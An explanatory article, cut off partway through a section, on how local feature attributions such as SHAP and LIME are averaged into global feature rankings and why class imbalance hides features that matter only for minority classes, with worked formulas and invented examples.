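# Averaging local feature attributions into global explanations, and why it should be done class by class on imbalanced data

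## Local attributions, global explanations and class imbalance

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's predictions. Analysts compute attributions for models too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. They often average the attributions over a whole dataset to get a single ranking of the inputs. This ranking depends heavily on which samples the dataset contains. If 99 of every 100 samples belong to one class, the overall average is nearly the same as the average for that class, and an input that matters only for the remaining 1 can rank near the bottom. The usual fix is to average within each class separately.

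### Explaining one prediction

A feature is one measurable property of a sample, such as a patient's blood pressure, the presence of a word in an email, or a permission that a phone app requests. A model takes a sample's $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number $f(x)$. A classifier is a model that sorts samples into classes, and its $f(x)$ is a score for one class, often the probability that the sample belongs to it. A classifier with several classes has a separate score $f_c$ for each class $c$, so the analyst must choose which score to explain.

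A local explanation explains one prediction. Here it is an attribution vector, which has one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the model's score and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives one patient a score of 0.80 and the average over all patients is 0.40. The attribution vector might be +0.30 for sneezing, +0.20 for headache and −0.10 for the absence of fatigue. These add up to 0.40, the difference between this patient's score and the average. A doctor can use the three numbers to judge whether the prediction was based on sensible evidence.

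There are dozens of ways to produce such a vector. Three of them come up repeatedly in work on global explanations.

**Gradient times input** needs the least computation. It multiplies the rate at which the score changes with a feature by the feature's value: $\phi_j = x_j \, \partial f / \partial x_j$. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the multiplication with a linear model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if someone invests 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final 115,000 comes from the first. (The paper misprints the second product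 as 1,000.) For a linear model like this one, the products add up to the prediction. For other models they may not. For example, $f = x_1 x_2$ has an output of 1 at the point $(1, 1)$, but each product is 1, so they add up to 2.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced **LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which treats the model as a black box and so needs no gradients. To explain how a document was classified, LIME makes thousands of copies, each keeping a random subset of the document's words, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the black box's score from which words are present. Each copy $z$ gets a weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The linear model uses a limited number of words to keep the explanation readable, and its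 coefficients are the attributions. For images, patches of similar pixels replace words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models trained to use at most ten features for any sample, so the correct features were known, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on average. The linear fit holds only near the sample being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature can matter locally without mattering globally, and the reverse.

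**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's expected score when only the features in a subset $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give feature $j$ its Shapley value:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

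The bracket is the change in the expected score when the value of feature $j$ becomes known on top of those in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$. So $\phi_j$ is the average change that feature $j$ brings, over all possible orders. In any one order the changes lead step by step from the score with nothing known to the score with everything known, which gives the property that makes SHAP popular:

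$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference data, the samples that stand in for the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, give missing features zero, and never lower a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

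SHAP handles the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ correctly. With unknown features set to zero, the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature one half, for a total of 1. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, where $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient. If the average investor in the earlier example puts 80,000 dollars into the first investment and 3,000 into the second, the SHAP values are $1.05 \times 20{,}000 = 21{,}000$ and $10 \times (-2{,}000) = -20{,}000$. Their sum is the 1,000 by which this investor's 115,000 exceeds the average of 114,000. Gradient times input gave the second investment a positive share because its baseline is investing nothing, whereas the baseline for SHAP is the average investor. Both are valid, but an analyst has to know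 which baseline was used, and the choice of reference data can change the values considerably.

Exact Shapley values require the model's expected score on $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Most implementations therefore estimate the values by sampling. Decision trees are an exception because Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found an algorithm that computes the exact values in polynomial time. This made it practical to explain every sample in a dataset rather than a chosen few. SHAP is now close to a default, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that clinical researchers often treat it as the "gold standard" for individual predictions.

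Even so, the methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They put much of the disagreement down to different assumptions, above all about what it means for a feature to be absent. A global explanation built from local ones depends on the same assumptions.

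### From one prediction to a whole dataset

Stacking the attribution vectors of many samples gives an attribution matrix, with one row per sample and one column per feature. For $N$ samples and $d$ features it has $N \times d$ entries. Here is one for three patients, again with invented numbers and an average score of 0.40:

| Patient | Sneezing | Headache | Fatigue | Row sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
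| 1 | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.30 | 0.70 |

A global explanation, in the broad sense that van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, give the term, is an account of how a model makes its decisions in general. The kind at issue here is narrower: a reduction of the attribution matrix to one number per column, and so to a ranking of features. Ribeiro and colleagues already built such a matrix from LIME explanations and scored its columns, in order to decide which samples to show a user. With SHAP values the common choice is to average the sizes of the entries in each column. (Ancona and colleagues use "global attribution" for something else, namely any attribution that measures a feature's whole contribution to one prediction, such as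 gradient times input.)

The reduction assumes that entries in the same column are comparable, even though they come from different predictions. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt this for LIME, because the size of an attribution depends on how many features share the explanation and on the score that the linear model approximates. The healthcare guide raises a similar concern about SHAP and advises against using it to compare individual patients across subgroups.

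Local accuracy does not help much here, because it constrains the row sums of the matrix, while a global explanation averages each column. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) rejects one way of testing SHAP because a completely fabricated attribution matrix with the right row sums would pass just as well, since the predictions alone determine those sums. In the table above, one could move each patient's entire row sum into the fatigue column, and every row would still add up to the same total.

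### Uses of a global explanation

The most persuasive use of local attributions is detecting a model that relies on an artefact, a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it classified the animals by their background. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten people trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the same people saw LIME explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

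A less artificial case in the same paper is a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting", a message-header word that appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many such features scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

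People found these faults by reading a handful of local explanations. Nobody can read a hundred thousand, so a summary is useful. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a hospital model that predicts how long a procedure will take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. They couldn't see the swap in the model's overall error, but when they attributed the error to individual features and plotted each feature's contribution over time, it was clear in the feature for one of the rooms. The same plots also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary problem with the configuration of the electronic records.

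Analysts also use global scores to choose features. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the features with the largest average SHAP values and fits a simple linear model to the black box's output using only those features. This is a reasonable way to decide what to put in a table, but it is harder to justify as a way to decide which features a new model needs. Sarpong and Commey point to published counterexamples in which the properties that uniquely define Shapley values do not lead to a good subset. In either case, a feature that ranks low because few samples use it is dropped without further examination.

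Global explanations are also useful for reporting. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that a customer refused credit wants a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators care more about global ones. Financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities. The paper gives the example of a bank supervisor using SHAP to find which factors contributed most to applicants' credit scores in general, but the answer depends on who the applicants were.

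### Class imbalance

A dataset has class imbalance when some of its classes have far more samples than others. The mortality data that Lundberg and colleagues used is a mild case. Of 14,407 people in an American health survey, 4,785 had a recorded death during roughly twenty years of follow-up and 9,622 did not, a ratio of about one to two. Their model estimated risk over time rather than sorting people into two classes, but the counts still illustrate imbalance. Datasets on fraud, rare diseases and malware can be much more imbalanced.

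Accuracy, the share of samples that a classifier gets right, is the familiar example of what imbalance does to an average. On the mortality data, a "classifier" that predicts survival for everybody is right 66.8% of the time and identifies none of the deaths. In general, if class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the samples and the classifier's accuracy within that class is $A_c$, then overall accuracy is

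$$A = \sum_c \pi_c A_c$$

Accuracy weights each class by its size. Suppose the rare class is 1% of the data. A classifier that finds every rare sample and gets 99% of the common ones right has an accuracy of $0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 1 = 99.01\%$. A classifier that never predicts the rare class has an accuracy of 99%. Their accuracies differ by only 0.01 percentage points, although the first could be very useful and the second is worthless.

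The formula holds for any quantity that is computed for each sample and then averaged over all samples, so it applies to the size of an attribution as well as to accuracy.

### Notation

Here $i$ always stands for a sample and $j$ for a feature. Papers differ in their choice of indices; Lundberg and Lee, for example, use $i$ for features.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$, $d$ | number of samples, number of features |
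| $\phi_{ij}$ | attribution of feature $j$ in sample $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the attribution matrix |
| $n_c$ | class size: the number of samples in class $c$ |
| $\pi_c = n_c / N$ | class share: the fraction of all samples that belong to class $c$ |

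## How averaging works and which features it hides

### Absolute values, column averages, ranks

The standard way to turn an attribution matrix into a global explanation has three steps. First drop the signs, so that −0.15 becomes 0.15. Then average each column over all $N$ samples, which gives feature $j$ its mean absolute attribution:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_{ij}|$$

Finally, sort the features from the largest $I_j$ to the smallest.

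For the three flu patients in the earlier table, the sizes for sneezing are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.233. Headache (0.20, 0.10, 0.05) and fatigue (0.10, 0.15, 0.10) both average 0.117. So sneezing ranks first and the other two tie, although headache mostly raised the score and fatigue mostly lowered it.

The result is in the units of the model's score. Sneezing moved the predicted probability of flu up or down by an average of 23 percentage points per patient. The three means add up to 0.467, but the scores differ from the baseline of 0.40 by only 0.30 on average. Local accuracy no longer holds after dropping the signs, because opposing contributions within a patient add up instead of cancelling. The sum of the $I_j$ is therefore only an upper limit on the average distance between a prediction and the baseline.

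This is the default in SHAP, the most popular software. The documentation for its *bar plot* defines a feature's global importance as the mean absolute SHAP value for that feature over all the samples supplied, and the chart has at most ten bars unless the user asks for more. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers who had experience with interpretability tools. All ten used this ranking somewhere in their work, for example to check that a model relied on reasonable features, to choose features for closer study, or to explain the model to colleagues. One called ranking features "somewhat arbitrary", and some pointed out that the mean neglects rare features with a large influence. Researchers have designed other measures of global importance from scratch, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*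 (2025) notes that in practice scientists also tend to aggregate local attributions.

### The signed mean and cancellation

An obvious alternative is to keep the signs. The signed mean of feature $j$ is

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{ij}$$

For the flu patients, the average attribution is +0.133 for sneezing, +0.083 for headache and −0.050 for fatigue. These averages sum to 0.167, which is how far the three patients' average score of 0.567 is above the baseline.

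The drawback is cancellation. Take a feature worth +1 in half the samples and −1 in the other half. Its mean absolute attribution is 1, but its signed mean is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

A feature that the model ignores completely also has a signed mean of zero.

It is easy to build a model that behaves like this. Kim and colleagues use one to prove that a feature's importance and its direction are separate things:

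$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\bigl(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr) + cX_2$$

The two features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and $X_1$ is symmetric around zero. The SHAP values are then the two terms of the sum. Set $a = 1$ and let $X_1$ be 0 with probability 1/2 and $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ with probability 1/4 each. The first term is −1 in half the samples and +1 in the other half, as in the example above. Body temperature might act this way in a model of medical risk, since fever and hypothermia are both bad signs. A straight line fitted to the score has a slope of zero in $X_1$, so the feature's effect is neither positive nor negative overall.

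But the signed mean of $X_2$ is also zero, even though its effect has a clear direction. If $c$ is positive, a higher $X_2$ always means a higher score. A signed mean of zero is therefore poor evidence that an effect has no direction. With SHAP values, it often just reflects the choice of reference data. Kim and colleagues instead take the direction from the coefficients of a fitted linear model.

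Cancellation is a particular problem for features that separate two classes. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the fraud score of every fraudulent payment and subtracts 1 from the score of every honest one. If the classes are equally large, the feature's signed mean is zero, even though it separates the classes perfectly. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the mean is $0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98$, which is almost exactly right for the honest payments but has the wrong sign for the fraudulent ones.

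There is at least one setting where cancellation is exactly what the analyst wants. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains, for each sample, the probability that the model gives to that sample's true label $y$. The signed means then satisfy

$$\sum_j \bar{\phi}_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[f_y(x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[f_y(x')\bigr]$$

The first term is the accuracy of drawing each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities. The second is the accuracy that remains if the prediction comes from an unrelated sample $x'$, so that the features carry no information about the label. Each signed mean is therefore that feature's share of the accuracy gained by using the features, and cases where the feature misled the model should count against those where it helped.

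Class imbalance affects this version too. Suppose a two-class model always gives probability 0.9 to the true label. With equal classes, the second term is 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide among the features. With a 1% minority, the second term rises to 0.884, because a prediction made for an unrelated sample usually favours the majority class, which is usually the true label. That leaves only 0.016 to divide among the features.

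Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use both means to shrink large time-series datasets by discarding uninformative channels and time points. They rank the features once by the absolute value of the signed mean, which plays down features with mixed signs, and once by the mean absolute attribution, which picks out features with large attributions of either sign. They cut each ranking where the scores level off and keep only the features that survive both cuts. On real datasets they discarded 80–90% of the data, and classifiers trained on the remainder had accuracy comparable to those trained on the full data. However, a feature with an attribution of +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half would fail the first cut because its signed mean is zero, even if it ranked high by mean absolute attribution.

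Whether that is a mistake depends on which score the analyst explained. If the analyst always explained the predicted class's score, a feature that supports the predicted class in both classes has positive attributions in both, so they don't cancel when averaged. If the analyst always explained the fraud score, the same feature has positive attributions in one class and negative attributions in the other, so they can cancel.

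### Scaling each vector before averaging

Even without signs, attribution vectors that are much larger than the others can dominate the average. For example, two samples might have the attribution vectors $(4, 1)$ and $(0.1, 0.4)$. In both samples, one feature's attribution is four times the other's, but the larger attribution belongs to a different feature in each. The mean absolute attributions are $(2.05, 0.7)$, almost entirely because of the first sample.

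One can divide each vector by its total absolute size before averaging:

$$\tilde{\phi}_{ij} = \frac{|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\phi_{ik}|}$$

The first vector has a total of 5 and becomes $(0.8, 0.2)$. The second has a total of 0.5 and becomes $(0.2, 0.8)$. The mean of the scaled vectors is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the two features tie.

The raw mean measures how far a feature moves a sample's score on average, while the scaled mean measures the feature's average share of an explanation. Scaling therefore makes every sample count equally, whether its score moved a lot or hardly at all.

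Scaling is most justified when attribution sizes are not comparable between samples, as van der Linden and colleagues suspect of LIME. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025), which links features that tend to be influential together, offers row scaling as an option to keep a few samples with unusually large attributions from dominating. The scaling adds a small constant to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when a row contains only zeros.

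The case for scaling each vector before averaging is weaker with SHAP values. They are already in the units of the score, so a small vector usually means that the features had little effect on it. Scaling treats $(0.001, 0.004)$ exactly like $(0.1, 0.4)$, so if the smaller vector is mostly estimation noise, that noise counts as much in the average as the larger vector.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares dividing a vector by its total with dividing it by its Euclidean length, dividing it by its largest entry, and replacing its entries with their ranks, though it averages over repeated fits of a model rather than over samples. These choices all keep the order of the features within a vector, but they can change the order after averaging. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) divides by the Euclidean length to compare attribution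 methods whose outputs are on different scales. It avoids dividing by the largest entry because that makes the result too sensitive to outliers.

A method with "norm" in its name does not necessarily put samples on an equal footing. Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, multiply the size of each attribution by its share of the vector's total, then average over only those explanations that use the feature. For the two vectors above this gives

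$$\left(\frac{0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{2},\ \frac{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4}{2}\right) = (1.61,\ 0.26)$$

The first feature now leads by a factor of 6.2, compared with 2.9 for the raw mean, so in this case the larger vector has more influence than it had without weighting.

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They asked people which of four heat maps best showed the pixels that distinguish a given digit from the other nine. In 83 valid surveys, NormLIME got 939 of 1,660 votes and an aggregate of ordinary LIME explanations got 438. In a second test, they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Deleting half the pixels did not reduce accuracy with either the NormLIME or the SHAP ranking, but when 60% or more were deleted, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. Ahern and colleagues credit the normalisation for the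 clearer heat maps. However, the LIME aggregate was the square root of the sum of squared weights and was not divided by the number of explanations that use a pixel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

### Prevalence times size

The mean absolute attribution combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters when it does. To separate the two, let $N_j$ be the number of samples in which feature $j$ has a non-zero attribution. Samples with a zero add nothing to the sum, so one can leave them out and multiply and divide by $N_j$:

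$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\phi_{ij}\neq 0} |\phi_{ij}| = \underbrace{\frac{N_j}{N}}_{p_j} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\phi_{ij}\neq 0} |\phi_{ij}|}_{m_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the prevalence and $m_j$ is the average size where present. If $N_j = 0$, the mean is zero. Their product alone does not determine the two factors $p_j$ and $m_j$. A mean of 0.02 could come from a feature that adds 2.0 to the score of one sample in a hundred, or from one that adds 0.02 to every score.

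An invented dataset shows how far apart the two factors can be. It has 10,000 samples, of which 9,900 belong to the majority class and 100 to the minority. The model's score is a log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, so contributions can be larger than 1. Three features matter, each only in the samples listed, and their attributions are zero everywhere else:

| Feature | Non-zero in | Prevalence | Size where present | Overall mean |
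|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | every majority sample | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| B | every minority sample | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| C | ten minority samples | 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

Ranking the features by overall mean reverses their order by the size of their effects. When a feature is present, C multiplies the odds by about 20, B by 7.4 and A by 1.6, but A's mean is about 25 times B's and 165 times C's.

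Scaling the vectors makes this worse. A is the whole explanation in each majority sample, so its share there is 1. B's share is 1 in ninety minority samples. In the other ten, B's share is 0.4 and C's is 0.6. The scaled means are 0.99 for A, 0.0094 for B and 0.0006 for C, so A now leads B by a factor of 105. Scaling removes the advantage that B and C had from their large attributions, while the minority samples remain just as rare. A feature used only in minority samples can never have a scaled mean above the minority's share of the data.

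Text data has the opposite problem, where common features rank high just because they are frequent. Ribeiro and colleagues scored each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute LIME attributions. This gives the same ranking as mean absolute attribution, because neither taking a square root nor dividing by $N$ changes the order. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that this ranking favours words such as "the" and "and", whose many tiny attributions can add up to a large total.

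They tested the ranking on two neural networks, one that classified sentences as positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. From each document they removed the words that ranked highest globally and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. The drop was only slightly larger than for words chosen at random, and for the first few words removed it was no larger. Rankings that corrected for frequency or for the spread across classes did better. This is good evidence that the mean is a poor guide to which word matters most in a given document. It is weaker evidence that the mean fails to measure what it is meant to, a word's total influence over the collection, because removing the same number of words from every document favors words with large effects where they appear over words that appear in many documents.

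Prevalence is most useful for features that are usually absent, such as words or app permissions. SHAP values for a measurement such as blood pressure are rarely exactly zero, so its prevalence would be close to 1 and uninformative. An analyst can instead choose a threshold $t$ and split the mean into the part from attributions larger than $t$ and the part from the rest, but the split then depends on $t$.

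### How large a minority feature has to be

The same sum also splits by class. Grouping the samples of each class $c$, and multiplying and dividing by its size $n_c$, gives

$$I_j = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\left(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}|\phi_{ij}|\right) = \sum_c \pi_c I_{jc}$$

where $I_{jc}$ is the class-wise average. This is the accuracy formula from earlier with attribution sizes in place of correct answers.

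Now compare two features in a two-class dataset whose minority has share $\pi$. One matters only in the minority, with a class-wise average of $s_{\text{min}}$, and the other only in the majority, with a class-wise average of $s_{\text{maj}}$. Their overall means are $\pi s_{\text{min}}$ and $(1-\pi)s_{\text{maj}}$, so the minority feature ranks higher only if

$$\frac{s_{\text{min}}}{s_{\text{maj}}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

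The threshold is 1 for classes of equal size, 9 for a minority of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. For the mildly imbalanced mortality data, it is only 2. If both classes use both features, one feature ranks higher in the average only if its lead in the minority is more than $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times the other's lead in the majority.

In the invented dataset, B would need a size above $99 \times 0.5 = 49.5$ to outrank A, but its actual size is 2.0. C appears in only a tenth of the minority, so it would need a size above 495. These contributions would be absurdly large for a log-odds, since even 49.5 would multiply the odds by more than $10^{21}$.

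If the score is a probability, the condition is often impossible to meet. A SHAP value is an average of changes in an expected probability, so its size cannot exceed 1. With a 1% minority, a feature that affects only minority predictions has an overall mean size of at most 0.01. Any feature that affects only majority predictions will outrank it if its average size over majority cases is above $1/99$, or about one percentage point, even if the minority feature decides every minority prediction on its own.

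Features much weaker than A can also hide B. Suppose the model has ten more features, each of which moves every majority score by only 0.03. Each has a mean of 0.0297, which is above B's 0.02. Together with A, they fill the first eleven places, so a chart with ten bars has no separate bar for B.

### Rare, large effects in the mortality model

Lundberg and colleagues show the same loss of information in their mortality model, which uses boosted decision trees and 79 features of the 14,407 people. Its score is a log hazard, the logarithm of a person's relative rate of dying at any given time. They plotted the same attribution matrix as the usual bar chart of mean absolute attributions and as a beeswarm plot, which has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person, placed according to that person's SHAP value for the feature.

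Age comes first and sex second in both plots. Being a man rather than a woman adds about 0.6 to the log hazard, which multiplies the death rate by roughly 1.8 and is equivalent to about seven years of age. The plots differ further down, where blood protein has a short bar but its row in the beeswarm plot has a long tail of people whose high blood protein makes their predicted risk much higher. Many other medical measurements have similar tails, all stretching towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this is because there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long.

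A rough calculation shows why the bars miss these people. If men and women were equally numerous and the gap of 0.6 were the same for everyone, sex would have a SHAP value of +0.3 for men and −0.3 for women, giving a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.3. A blood test that added 1.0 to the log hazard of 100 people, multiplying their death rate by 2.7, and added nothing for anyone else would have a mean of $100/14{,}407 \approx 0.007$. That is about one fortieth of the mean for sex, although the test matters more than three times as much as sex for those 100 people.

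The tails are clear evidence that a feature can be minor on average and decisive for some individuals. They are not evidence about class imbalance specifically, because the people in the blood protein tail share an unusual measurement rather than a class label. Separate averages for those who died and those who survived might still hide how much the feature matters for these people.

### When the mean is the right number

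The mean still correctly gives the expected size of a feature's contribution to the score of a sample drawn at random from the data. In the invented dataset, A moves the scores by a total of 4,950, B by 200 and C by 30, so ranking A first is correct for anyone who wants to know which feature affects the scores most overall. A lender might reasonably ask this about its whole loan portfolio, provided that the samples it explains resemble the applicants it expects.

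The mean also has advantages over some alternatives. Lundberg and colleagues found that ranking features by their average SHAP values identified the important ones better than two traditional methods did. One method adds up the improvement from every tree split on a feature, and the other shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops. The median hides rare effects more than the mean does. The median attribution of both B and C is zero, the same as for a feature that the model never uses.

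Okeson and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a mean is sensitive to outliers. Both worries can be valid because a rare effect contributes to the mean in proportion to its size. In the invented dataset, a single sample would need an attribution of 4,950 to match A. An attribution that large is out of the question for a model that predicts log-odds, but not for one that predicts house prices in dollars, where one mansion might move a feature well up the ranking.

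The error is to treat the mean as a measure of whether the feature matters to anyone. Okeson and colleagues call inferring something about individuals from a summary of their group an ecological fallacy. They warn that an average can hide harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients or patients with certain existing conditions. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the default order emphasises "broad average impact" over rare effects of high magnitude, but users can sort by the largest absolute value instead.

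An analyst who uses this ranking to choose features for a smaller model might well delete C, since its mean of 0.003 is less than 1% of A's. Suppose C separates ten malicious apps from harmless ones, and the model gives each of the ten an 88% probability of being malware. Removing C's contribution of 3.0 from the log-odds lowers that probability to 27%, so a model with a 50% cut-off would let all ten through.

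## Other ways to summarise the same attributions

An analyst who had sorted the features by their largest attribution instead of their mean would have kept feature C. Changing the summary requires no retraining or class labels, only a different calculation on each column of the attribution matrix. But every alternative to the mean has its own weaknesses.

### Maximum, range and top-three frequency

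The maximum of a feature is its largest attribution by size, $\max_i |\phi_{ij}|$. The range keeps the signs and subtracts the lowest attribution from the highest:

$$R_j = \max_i \phi_{ij} - \min_i \phi_{ij}$$

The 5th-to-95th-percentile range is the difference between a feature's largest and smallest attributions after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The top-three frequency is the share of samples in which the feature has one of the three largest attributions by absolute value. Okeson and colleagues proposed this range, the full range and the top-three frequency as supplements to the mean. They describe the top-three frequency as letting each sample vote for three features.

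The table shows these summaries for the invented dataset of 10,000 samples. All attributions are assumed to be positive, and only non-zero ones count as votes. D is a new feature with an attribution of 4.0 in a single sample, which contains a misplaced decimal point.

| Feature | Mean | Maximum | Percentile range | Top-three frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 | 99% |
| B | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0 | 1% |
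| C | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| D | 0.0004 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.01% |

The range equals the maximum here because every feature has an attribution of zero in at least one sample.

Sorting by maximum reverses the order. That lifts C above A, but it also puts a typing error first. One sample is enough to set a maximum, and adding samples can raise it but never lower it. The documentation for SHAP's beeswarm plot lists this as the alternative order. Its example covers 32,561 people, so each feature's place depends on just one of them.

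Okeson and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people have unusually high losses. Those losses could be errors in the data or a real pattern in the population. The rankings can't show which, but they help a developer find the feature to check.

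Range and maximum can rank features differently, because the range favours features that raise some scores and lower others. A feature that adds 2 to some scores and subtracts 2 from others has a range of 4 and a maximum of 2. It ranks above a feature with attributions between 0 and 3 by range, but below it by maximum.

The percentile range is robust to typing errors, but it can miss features that matter only in a small class. If a feature has positive attributions in a class that makes up 4% of the data and zeros everywhere else, its percentile range is zero however large those attributions are. If B's class made up 6%, B's percentile range would be 2.0. Even A has a percentile range of zero in the table, because 99% of its attributions are identical. The measure works better for larger groups. In a mortality model that Okeson and colleagues trained on health-survey data, red and white blood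 cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count ranks high by percentile range. This suggests that the white cell count matters for a substantial group of people, while a few outliers may account for the range of the red cell count. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 5% is arbitrary, and someone looking for a 1% class could cut off 0.5% at each end instead.

Outliers barely affect the top-three frequency, because each sample counts only once towards a feature's frequency, however large the attribution. But a feature that matters only in a minority class can't have a frequency higher than that class's share of the data. The measure does help show whether a high mean comes from many samples or a few. In the income model, capital gain has the third-highest mean absolute attribution, 0.73, but is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours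 worked per week has a much lower mean, 0.43, but is in the top three for 34%.

### Squares and higher powers

A gentler change is to square the attributions before averaging them, which gives large attributions more weight. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value as the two most common global summaries. In the invented dataset, the mean squares are 0.2475 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.009 for C, so A's score is about 6 times B's instead of 25 times, and 27.5 times C's instead of 165 times.

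Both summaries belong to one family:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_{ij}|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

With $q = 1$ this is the mean absolute attribution, $q = 2$ gives the same ranking as the mean square, and as $q$ grows the result approaches the maximum. Consider again a feature that matters only in a minority with share $\pi$, and another that matters only in the majority, each with an effect of constant size. The minority feature ranks higher if

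$$\frac{s_{\text{min}}}{s_{\text{maj}}} > \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)^{1/q}$$

For a 1% minority, the threshold is 99 with $q = 1$, about 10 with $q = 2$ and about 3.2 with $q = 4$. B's effect is four times A's, so an exponent of 4 is enough to put B first. The full order is then B, C, A, D, with the typing error still last. This example makes the method look better than it is, because it is easy to pick an exponent when the right order is already known. There is no basis in the attributions for choosing 4 over 2 or 8.

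### Ranks where a feature is active

The top-three frequency counts all samples, including those where a feature was absent and so could not have ranked in the top three. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) use ranks only from samples where the feature is active. They measured how well reward models, which score a chatbot's responses as a stand-in for human judgement, predicted which of two responses a person had preferred. Then they trained a small network to predict that performance from differences between the two responses, such as their length or whether only one refused the request. The SHAP values for this network formed their attribution matrix.

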